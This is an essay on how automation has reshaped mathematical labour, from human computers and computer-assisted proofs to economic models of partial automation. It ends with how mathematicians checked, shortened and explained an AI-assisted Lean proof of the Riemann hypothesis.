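Calculating machines first changed who did the arithmetic and what they were paid. Reliable desk calculators went on sale in the nineteenth century, and Daston reports that about 18,000 Arithmometers, the best-known model, were in use by 1910. Desk calculators caught on in insurance, railways and government statistics long before they did in science. A 1933 survey of the available machines found that scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with pen and paper and printed tables.

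At about that time, the office that produced Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, the tables sailors used to find their position, began to mechanise. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, wanted to rent a punch-card machine to calculate the moon's positions. The rental, cards, electricity and extra wages came to £607, against £500 a year by the old method. He also had to hire more people and plan their work in far more detail. Before, he could ask one experienced man for a table of the moon's movements and collect the finished copy four or five months later. Now six or seven people followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work took 20 or 30 percent of the whole calculation.

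In the end the new methods were at least 20 percent cheaper. Part of the saving came from wages, because Comrie gave up the "old-time highly-paid computers", many of whom worked at home with logarithm tables, and hired young unmarried women to run machines in the office. The machines replaced skilled workers with cheaper ones but did not, at least at first, reduce the number of people who calculated. The skill moved to the planners. Georges Bolle, who introduced similar machines at a French railway, described his approach as "First organize, then mechanize."

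The Second World War raised the demand for arithmetic again. Gunners needed tables for aiming at different ranges and in different winds and temperatures, and according to Smithsonian magazine, one trajectory took 30 to 40 hours to calculate by hand. The U.S. Army recruited women with mathematics degrees to do these calculations at the University of Pennsylvania. Engineers there were building ENIAC, an early electronic computer that could calculate a trajectory in about half a minute. In June 1945 the Army picked six of the women to operate it.

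After that, the occupation of human computer shrank and then disappeared. According to the Mathematical Association of America's review of *When Computers Were Human*, Grier's history of the subject, the large computing offices were gone within two decades of the war, and "a whole segment of the scientific community went out of existence." Smithsonian magazine dates the end of hand computation to the 1980s, when there were enough electronic computers to meet demand. Both dates could be right if the big offices closed first and smaller teams survived inside laboratories. Pocket calculators reached engineers in the early 1970s and schools soon afterwards, and they replaced printed logarithm tables.

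Some human computers benefited from the change. The women who operated ENIAC developed techniques that became basic to programming. Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of Black women computers at the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, became an expert in the programming language Fortran and helped others switch to programming. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, human computers were soon writing many of the programs for space missions.

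Dutykh has these cases in mind when he writes that the same people took the higher jobs. But the cases are famous partly because they turned out well, and even in them some people lost out. Vaughan lost her position as a manager when Langley reorganised its computing in 1958. In about 1970 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory replaced the job title "computer" with "engineer" and began to require an engineering degree of every new recruit, which shut out people like those it had hired before. In the summary of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Grier calls human computers "blue collar mathematicians", people whose social or economic position had kept them out of scientific careers. Computing had been one of their few ways into science, and the better jobs that followed were not open to all of them.

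People whose main skill was fast arithmetic lost the most. In his Noahpinion post *The end of the age of heroes*, the economics blogger Noah Smith recalls a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head, often faster than Smith could with a calculator. Employers used to value that ability highly, but it is now a party trick.

### What happened to mathematicians

The mathematics profession grew while the occupation of human computer was dying out. According to federal education statistics, American universities awarded about 160 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 1950 and more than 1,200 in 1970. The number then fell to about 700 by 1980, when universities were hiring less. The expansion of universities and Cold War spending on science were probably the main causes of the earlier growth, so it does not show that computers created jobs for mathematicians. It does show that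 a machine can take over arithmetic completely without reducing the demand for people who prove theorems and teach.

Mathematicians' work changed too. A computer follows a method exactly, so someone has to invent the method and prove that it converges, meaning that its answers get as close as one likes to the correct one. This work became a large part of numerical analysis, the study of methods of calculation. The Tables Project became the basis for two research institutes in the field, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at the National Bureau of Standards. Blanch ended her career studying supersonic air flow for the Air Force.

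Computers also gave mathematicians new things to explain. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou, at Los Alamos, simulated a chain of weights joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it kept returning almost to where it had started. Dutykh credits this run with starting a branch of pure mathematics, which nobody would have had reason to begin without the computer.

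Human computers lost their jobs when machines became better at arithmetic, because arithmetic was all they were paid to do. For mathematicians it was one task among many, and often someone else already did it for them, so the machines gave them more time for the rest of their work.

### Computer algebra and the four colour theorem

Computer algebra is closer to proving theorems than arithmetic is, because it automates some of the reasoning in research. A computer algebra system is a program that manipulates formulas as well as numbers, such as by turning x² − 5x + 6 into (x − 2)(x − 3). In the nineteenth century the French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about twenty years working out and checking a formula for the position of the moon. In 1970 André Deprit and two colleagues repeated the calculation on a computer in about 20 hours and found only three mistakes, two of which resulted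 from the third.

Some of these programs produce proofs. In the triangle of numbers that begins 1, then 1 1, then 1 2 1, then 1 3 3 1, each number is the sum of the two above it. The squares of the numbers in the row 1 3 3 1 add up to 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20, which is the middle number of the row twice as far down, 1 6 15 20 15 6 1. The same is true of every row. Mathematicians used to need ingenuity to prove facts like this one at a time. In the 1990s Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger showed how a computer could prove a very large class of them automatically.

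Nobody stopped being a mathematician because of this, but such proofs are no longer much of an achievement. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh predicts that AI will have the same effect more widely, with mathematicians valuing problems less as they become easier to solve. The article gives the example of optimization, which means finding the best solution to a problem, such as the largest value of a function. Optimization was once more central to pure mathematics, but it moved towards applications after computers made many of its problems routine in the middle of the twentieth century. There was still plenty of work in optimization, but pure mathematicians did less of it.

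The most famous theorem proved with a computer's help says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether this was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that none of the arrangements could appear in it. Replacing an arrangement with something simpler gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours because the original was the smallest that needed five. The program confirmed that the four-colouring could be adjusted and extended to the original map, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five.

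Many mathematicians were unhappy with the computer proof of the four colour theorem because it took more than a thousand hours of computing, far too much to check by hand. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that the profession adapted by setting new standards for such proofs. Authors now publish code that others can rerun, confine the computation to clearly stated steps and add tests that would reveal a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, a program similar to Lean.

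The computer took over one stage of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem. They chose the strategy and specified exactly what the computer should check. The proof then created more work for other mathematicians, who spent years simplifying and then formalizing it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, describe AI as "a natural evolution of human tools". But they think that earlier tools mostly affected secondary parts of a profession, such as communicating results, and left people to create the results, whereas modern AI can automate much of the creative process itself.

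Algebra was also a tool, and unlike the printing press or typesetting software, it changed how mathematicians made discoveries. In 1637 René Descartes showed how to turn curves into equations, so that people could solve geometrical problems by manipulating symbols. Isaac Newton complained that such methods were "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea", and he thought that people who used them could not really understand what they were doing. Mathematicians came to study the techniques for their own sake, and calculus grew out of them. In the Los Alamos simulation, too, a tool helped to create results. With all these tools, a person still had to work out each argument or write each program.

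Some features of the old cases carry over to AI. Blanch's discovery about errors applies to language models, since a second copy of a model may well miss the mistake that the first one made. A formal proof in Lean serves the same purpose as her differences, because it checks the result by a different method. Proof standards adapted after 1976 and have begun to adapt again, with Lean proofs of AI results now common. Some of what OpenAI's staff did during the Navier–Stokes work also resembled Comrie's work, as they moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from one group to another.

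However, Comrie had to break his calculation into a hundred or more sets of instructions before the machines could help. Language models mostly don't need this. For most of the October manuscripts, OpenAI's staff gave an agent a single prompt, and the model worked out the steps. Bolle's rule about organising first no longer applies, and AI also takes over the planning that kept supervisors so busy in the 1930s. In de Prony's workshop, AI would replace the planners as well as the people doing the adding, and sometimes the mathematicians who chose the formulas.

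Dutykh reports an objection from the mathematician Nilima Nigam, who says that calculators automated tasks that had no value when done by hand, whereas AI automates the parts of the work that mathematicians value most. He replies that the human computers at Langley would have disagreed that their work had no value, and that they still moved up. He is right about how they saw their work, but this weakens his case, because their profession vanished even though they valued it.

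Nigam's point is stronger as a claim about status. Mathematicians had already handed most of their arithmetic to assistants, and they did not become professors by calculating quickly. They get their posts largely by proving theorems, so losing that task would hurt their status more than losing arithmetic did.

The earlier changes were also slower. More than a century passed between the first Arithmometers and the closing of the large computing offices, so most people could finish a career in the occupation they had entered. Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that deep conjectures were still beyond an AI working entirely on its own, though they expected AI to help people with them soon. Two months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in response to a single query. By the end of November Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A doctoral student who began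 in 2025 has seen AI go from writing proofs badly to often writing them better than her supervisor, all before she finishes her degree.

AI differs from earlier tools mainly in what work it leaves for people to move up to. Logarithm tables helped with multiplication and little else, and Fortran was worth learning because computers could not write their own programs. All work above arithmetic was safe from automation for decades. The equivalent step for mathematicians would be to spend more time choosing problems, forming definitions and building theories. There is little evidence so far on how well AI does these things, but the systems that prove theorems can also attempt them, which a table or calculator could not.

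## When does automating part of a job create more work, and when less?

Calculating machines put human computers out of work but left mathematicians with plenty to do. Economists explain such differences by looking at the tasks that make up each job. When a machine takes over some of those tasks, whether the job grows or shrinks depends partly on the machine and partly on factors largely unrelated to it, such as how much more of the product people want when it gets cheaper.

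### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a standard version of this approach, in which automation has a displacement effect. In mathematics, this effect is the time a researcher no longer spends looking for a proof because an agent has found it.

Automation also has a productivity effect. It makes the product cheaper, so people want more of it, and each extra unit still needs human work on the tasks that machines have not taken over. If proofs became cheaper, a company that designs encryption might want security proofs for ten schemes instead of one, and someone would have to decide what each proof should establish.

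Finally, new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. AI has already created some new tasks in mathematics, such as confirming that a statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean, writing the verifiers for Epoch AI's open problems, and refereeing the models' answers in First Proof.

In this model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but they may not arrive as fast as old ones disappear. American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper, which they attribute to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. The new tasks may also go to different people. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Machines can take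 over new tasks too. Formalization became a speciality only after programs like Lean existed, and AI can already do much of it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical result takes mathematicians 100 hours: 60 to find the proof, 15 to check it, and 25 to choose the problem and explain the answer. AI cuts the time people spend finding the proof to 3 hours. Checking doubles to 30 hours because nobody on the team wrote the argument. Choosing and explaining still take 25 hours, so the total falls to 58.

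If mathematicians produce the same number of results as before, they now need 42 percent fewer hours. To work as many hours as before, they would have to produce 100/58, or about 1.72, times as many results. Total human work therefore grows only if universities and other buyers want more results than that.

Whether automating part of a job creates more or less work depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. Let h be the number of human hours per result, and suppose for now that the cost of a result is proportional to h. If ε is constant, the number of results that people want is proportional to h^(−ε). Total hours are that number multiplied by h, so they are proportional to h^(1−ε). As h falls, total hours fall if ε is below 1 and rise if ε is above 1. The table applies this rule to a field that used to produce 1,000 results a year in 100,000 hours.

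| Elasticity ε | Results a year with AI | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 58,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,313 | 76,000 |
| 1 | 1,724 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2,973 | 172,000 |

For any product, whether automation adds or cuts jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until new technology lets each of them make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm lays off nine workers. If they want more than 100 a day at the lower price, it hires.

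### Why the rule fails when AI does nearly everything

If ε is above 1, the formula implies that total human work keeps growing as h shrinks. With ε = 2 and only one human hour per result, the field in the table would produce ten million results a year and employ a hundred times as many people as before. This is absurd, partly because human hours are not the only cost. Even a result that takes no human time costs money to compute.

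Suppose the computing for each result costs as much as two hours of a mathematician's pay. If each result also takes h hours of human time, the number of results people want is proportional to (h + 2)^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand, and total human hours are proportional to h(h + 2)^(−ε). With ε = 2, cutting h from 100 to 58 still raises total hours by about 68 percent. They keep rising until h reaches 2, when they are 13 times the original level, and then they fall. When a result takes 36 seconds of human time, total hours are about a quarter of the original level, and when it takes none, they are zero. In general, if computing costs as much as k hours of pay, total hours peak when h = k/(ε − 1).

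Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, likewise argues that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it. People wanted vastly more arithmetic as it became cheaper, but the successors of de Prony's workers still lost their jobs.

### Fixed budgets and busy readers

In university mathematics, ε is probably not above 1. A department with a fixed salary budget pays for the same number of hours however many results they yield. In the example, it would get 1,724 results instead of 1,000 for the same money, which is the case of ε = 1. A fixed budget therefore keeps human work from growing, and also from shrinking as long as all the money goes to mathematicians' salaries. Hours fall if the department spends some of it on computing, or if the university moves posts to other subjects. The restricted endowments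 that Etingof and Gerovitch describe would keep posts from being moved to other subjects, but might not stop the department from spending on computing.

Readers' time also limits demand. Suppose that each result takes 100 hours to produce and 100 hours to read, say twenty people at five hours each. If AI cuts production time by 42 percent, to 58 hours, the total time falls by only 21 percent, from 200 hours to 158. Even if ε were 1 for this total time, people would want only about 1.27 times as many results, and the hours spent producing them would fall by 27 percent. Reading hours would rise by the same amount, so mathematicians would be just as busy, provided their employers count reading as part of the job.

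*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a similar limit in its model of the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing becomes abundant, but the cost of verifying the output depends on people's time and experience, which remain scarce. Lean eases this limit in mathematics, but people still have to decide which correct theorems are worth their time.

Demand may be more elastic in companies that build mathematics into products, since their customers don't have to read the proofs, but most pure mathematics has no such customers.

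### Bottlenecks

So far the example has treated tasks as separate blocks of hours. In many jobs, though, one badly done task spoils the rest. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to machines that take over part of a job. In the model, the value of the product is found by multiplying together the qualities of all the tasks, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

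Suppose a mathematician has 40 hours to choose a problem, prove a theorem, check it and explain it. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of her work is the four qualities multiplied together. If she spends ten hours on each task, the value is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If a machine proves the theorem at quality 6, which is lower than hers, she can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks, and the value rises to about 14,200. Handing over the proof would increase the value even if the machine's quality were only 4.3.

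If machines also take over checking and explaining, and do all their tasks at quality 10, she can spend all 40 hours choosing the problem, and the value is 40,000. Replacing her with a machine that chose at quality 10, as she used to, would bring the value back down to 10,000. Better machines for the other three tasks make her more valuable still, because her quality multiplies theirs. But once a machine can choose at 40, the quality she now reaches by doing nothing else, it can replace her without loss. A commenter on Imas's post warned white-collar workers that, on this model, their value will keep rising until they suddenly lose it.

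The strongest economic argument that AI could be good for mathematicians, even if it takes over most of their tasks, comes from Gans and Goldfarb. They conclude that labour income can rise when a job is partly automated, and that the usual measures, which add up how many of a job's tasks AI could do, overstate displacement. Their argument assumes that every task is essential to the buyer. Correctness fits that assumption, because a false proof is worthless however well someone explains it, but explanation may not be essential. A company that needs a theorem for its software might accept a formal proof that nobody understands. Explanation would then stop being a bottleneck even if no machine had learned to do it.

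People can also lose tasks that they still do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI may do several in a row, a "chain", while a person checks only the end. Suppose that a proof has three steps, and that checking an agent's work takes a mathematician five hours, whether she checks one step or a whole chain. The agent always gets the first and last steps right but the middle one only half the time, while she can do the middle step herself in four hours. Taken alone, the middle step should be hers, because the agent would need two attempts on average, or ten hours of checking. But if she does it, she also has to check the agent's first step before she begins and its last step afterwards, for a total of 14 hours. If the agent does all three steps, she checks only the end result, twice on average,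 which takes ten hours, so she gives up the middle step.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this pattern in records of how people use AI. AI does adjacent steps more often than chance would predict, and it is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the steps around it. Their model also implies that better AI may change little until it passes some threshold, then suddenly change who does many of the steps. Mathematics suits long chains of AI steps unusually well, because a formal proof makes the final check easy.

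### Which part of the job disappears

Pay and employment may move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared two American occupations that lost routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the harder problem-solving. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

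One explanation is that workers must be able to do every task that remains in a job. Automating the hardest tasks therefore lets more people do the job and pushes pay down, while automating the easy ones leaves a job that fewer people can do.

The same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. For a mathematician known for solving hard problems, proving theorems is the expert part, so AI should make her skill less scarce. For one who develops a theory and leaves many of the smaller proofs to students, proving them is closer to supporting work, and AI might make her judgement more valuable. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe the effect on pay as a race between productivity, which raises wages, and the entry of newly qualified people, which lowers them.

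Autor and Thompson's employment result probably does not carry over to universities. Their model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, so an occupation can absorb the people who newly qualify. When the number of posts is fixed, a larger pool of able mathematicians mostly means more applicants for each post. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for their work, rather than because few people qualified.

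Junior researchers' jobs are more exposed to automation than professors' jobs. Imas argues that employers have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks, because automating the last task saves a whole salary. Professors teach, supervise and sit on committees as well as prove theorems, whereas many postdocs do little besides research. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, similarly finds that protecting the bundle of tasks in a top job can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a tenured professor might ask an AI agent to prove lemmas that she would once have given to a postdoc.

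### Comparative advantage and its limit

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at everything. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who used it to explain trade between countries. Suppose that in a day a mathematician can either write one explanation or find a tenth of a proof, while a day of computing produces either two explanations or twenty proofs. The computer is better at both. But using it to write one explanation means giving up ten proofs, while the mathematician gives up only a tenth of one. As long as computing is scarce, she should write the explanations and leave the proofs to the computer.

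This reasoning shows that she will have useful work, but not how much anyone will pay her for it. If a day of computing costs $100, the computer can write an explanation for $50, and nobody has a financial reason to pay her more than that for an equally good one. If the price of computing halves, the most she can earn for a day's work drops to $25. She may then have to find another job, even though she keeps her comparative advantage.

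*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do all economically valuable work and computing power grows without limit. In this model, workers' pay approaches the value of the computing needed to replace them. Pay does not fall to zero, because human work still saves scarce computing, and the average wage ends up higher than it was before such AI. But workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero.

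He also explains why people and machines would not simply specialise. If machines did some kinds of essential work and people did others, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed, and the shortage of human output would hold back the whole economy. So it becomes worthwhile to automate the human part as well. People may keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as the arts and perhaps academic economics, but the cost of automating that work still caps their pay. Pure mathematics could plausibly belong in that group.

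The cap may come early in mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that mathematics and logic need relatively little computing, whereas seeing, moving and handling objects need enormous amounts, so physical work may stay with people much longer. Each of the October results probably cost between $1,100 and $11,000, including the cost of failed attempts. If finding a proof takes a mathematician 60 hours, as in the example, a buyer who could get it from AI at that price would pay her at most about $18 to $183 an hour. That limit applies only to problems that AI can solve, and the model failed on about ten out of every eleven.

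*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives a more hopeful account of the work human experts would move to. Its model places questions along a line by their distance from existing knowledge. Routine workers extrapolate from that knowledge, so they can answer only nearby questions. Geniuses, human or AI, can work out new answers, with effort that rises with the square of the distance. AI geniuses are available without limit but are less efficient than human ones. If a question at distance d takes a person d² units of effort and AI 2d², AI needs 0.01 more units at a distance of 0.1 but 0.25 more at 0.5. Scarce human geniuses should therefore take the questions furthest from existing knowledge. AI takes those in between, and in the long run it displaces the routine workers too, unless it is much less efficient than the best people.

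This fits the hope that mathematicians will move to strange new questions while AI works through the stated conjectures. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is never more efficient than the best people. If the two are equally efficient, the human advantage is zero at every distance, and there is no reason in the model to send people to the frontier. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on their paper, Garicano (2025) asks why anyone would hire a person when AI can do the same task for less, and notes that the evidence on jobs so far is mixed.

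People can earn more than the cost of a machine if they have a skill that machines lack. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models teams in which a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. Someone who coordinates better than the AI can earn more, even if it far exceeds her at everything else. One simulation starts with ten productive workers for every coordinator. As AI improves, the productive workers leave employment and the coordinators move into teams of AIs, though both groups' wages fall. The staff who passed ideas between groups of agents during the Navier–Stokes work were coordinators in this sense, and there were far fewer of them than agents.

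### What to measure

The models disagree about the future mostly because they assume different numbers, and people could measure several of these for mathematics.

| Quantity | Human work grows if | Human work shrinks if |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per result, h | It falls but stays well above the cost of computing, and demand is elastic | It approaches zero |
| Elasticity of demand, ε | It is above 1 | It is below 1 |
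| Research budgets | They grow as results get cheaper | Departments pay for computing out of fixed salary budgets |
| Cost of an AI result, including failures | It stays high compared with a mathematician's pay | It falls far below her pay for the same work |
| AI's quality at choosing and explaining | People who concentrate on these tasks remain clearly better | AI matches them, or buyers stop asking for explanations |

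Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, recommends recording how much time people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, along with the quality of the remaining work. The federal survey of doctorate holders records their main activities but not their hours per result, so mathematicians would have to keep time logs. The elasticity of demand is harder to measure, since nobody sells theorems at a posted price. The October release may give a rough idea, because it supplied 372 results at no charge. If other mathematicians study and build on most of them over the next few years, there was unmet demand for cheaper results. If they ignore all but a few dozen, readers' time was already limiting demand.

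## Is human effort moving to checking, explaining and choosing problems?

Before a proof found by AI becomes accepted knowledge, someone has to confirm that the theorem means what people intended, check the argument, work out its main idea, rewrite it so that others can learn from it, and judge whether it matters. If human effort is moving to these tasks, mathematicians should be spending more hours on them than before, and AI should be worse at them than at proving theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best test case, because dozens of people began working on it within days of its release and many kept public records.

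### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He worked on this argument with Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The argument grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler, related hypothesis about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems.

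Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 300 has at most 300 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 30 solutions.

Nothing in the whole numbers obviously corresponds to a repeated zero. Alpöge says he had a small model problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered the search towards the right version of it for the primes. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of numbers covered, so a sum over primes up to a million needs on the order of a thousand links.

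Alpöge credits this idea to Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge also admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He chose the target, contributed the starting idea and had a sense of which analogy to pursue, while Claude supplied much of the technical mathematics.

Alpöge also decided what to publish. He released only the Lean files, which contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, and promised to write the argument up properly. He first wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he had inflated the number as a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day.

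### Confirming that the statement is right

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a file, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgets this can prove something other than what she meant.

People did this work for the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports a project to add the zeta function and its relatives to Mathlib, Lean's main library, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a point other than 1 or a negative even number, then the point's real part is 1/2. The statement excludes the negative even numbers because they are known zeros. It excludes 1 because the zeta function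 has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

After Alpöge's release, volunteers put this statement in its own file, and two separate programs confirmed that it matched the theorem his library proves. The human work was reading a short definition and the definitions it depends on, which experts in Lean and number theory had already done.

This was an easy case, though, because the conjecture was famous and its formal statement had been in the library for more than a year. Few of the problems in OpenAI's October manuscripts are likely to have had a vetted formal statement already, and someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to check each new one. AI can draft these statements and look for mismatches with the original problems, but a model may repeat its own misreading when it checks.

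### Checking the proof

Lean's kernel is a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules to every step of a proof. Volunteers worried that such an enormous proof might exploit a bug in the kernel. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the extra checks they made. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. Several other checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, resting on set theory, that they cannot accept a false argument. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

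Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with Claude's help. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second kernel found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Andrew Sutherland, who ran similar checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero."

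Checking the formal proof consisted mostly of running programs and comparing their output, and the joint statement of confidence came out a day after the announcement. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof. So checking a formal proof now takes much less human time than checking a conventional one did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if human effort were moving to checking.

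AI is also taking over the writing of formal proofs, which might have become a large new job for people. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) describes how Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began in early 2024 to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. He and his collaborators wrote a detailed plan and coordinated volunteers. Almost two years later Math Inc., a company that had contributed to the project and then gone quiet, finished the formal proof with its AI agent, Gauss. The agent's success depended on the group's planning, but the group had not expected the company to finish without them.

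Avigad thinks the finished formalization has almost no value on its own, since nobody doubted the theorem. The group had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later projects, but AI-written code tends to be long and to serve only the task at hand. Math Inc. has since promised to help revise the code.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community effort in 2024 to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he expected it to take years. According to Anthropic, Claude then formalized the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean.

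Proofs in ordinary prose still take more of people's time. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them to find its faults, then reads it critically himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he writes that the models' objections often save him time, but that their agreement does not settle whether the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, includes similar accounts from leading researchers. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the results himself. Martin Hairer, an earlier medallist, checks AI's arguments for gaps, traces their sources and rewrites the arguments in his own words. These are a few prominent mathematicians' accounts of their own habits, so they show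 what careful checking involves but not how many mathematicians do it.

### Finding the idea

In the week after the announcement, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Lean's check doesn't show which of the 819,000 lemmas are central to the argument and which are routine.

People immediately began using AI to look for the idea behind the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, which it states in classical terms but does not prove. A reader who wants to know why those thirteen statements hold still has to consult the Lean code.

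On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter formal proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and another, written to be readable, has about 300,000. Every checker Rubinstein ran accepted the compact edition. Alpöge had predicted that others would quickly simplify his argument, and they shortened the code in five days with AI's help.

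Shorter code doesn't necessarily give people an idea they can hold in mind, but people are working on that too. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. This is probably the clearest sign of human effort moving to explanation, since few of them would have spent the first week of December this way a year earlier. Most theorems, though, will never draw such a crowd, because far fewer people want to understand them.

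The division of labour is easier to see in a smaller problem, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth described in *Claude's Cycles* (2026). The problem can be pictured as a building with m × m × m rooms. Each room has three one-way doors out, one to the next room in each of the three directions, and the last room in any row leads back to the first. Knuth wanted three round tours that each visit every room exactly once and together use every door exactly once. He had a solution for m = 3 and was looking for a rule for larger sizes.

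Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude. After 31 attempts over about an hour, Claude produced a rule for odd values of m, and Stappers tested it on odd values up to 101. Knuth then proved that the rule works for every odd m and showed that it is one of exactly 760 rules of the same kind. Claude did not find a general rule for even values.

Knuth asked the question, Claude found the answer while Stappers supervised and tested, and Knuth proved and explained it. This division of work reflects what Claude could do early in 2026. By October, OpenAI's model was writing complete proofs of open problems from a single prompt, so AI could probably have done much of Knuth's part too.

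### Writing for readers

AI's clean prose does not make its proofs easy to learn from. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI-written mathematics often explains trivial points at length, covers the new ones too briefly and fails to relate the result to earlier work. He also thinks the writing can be too smooth. When a person finds part of a proof difficult, the writing usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao calls this "natural friction", and he came to understand the mathematician Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

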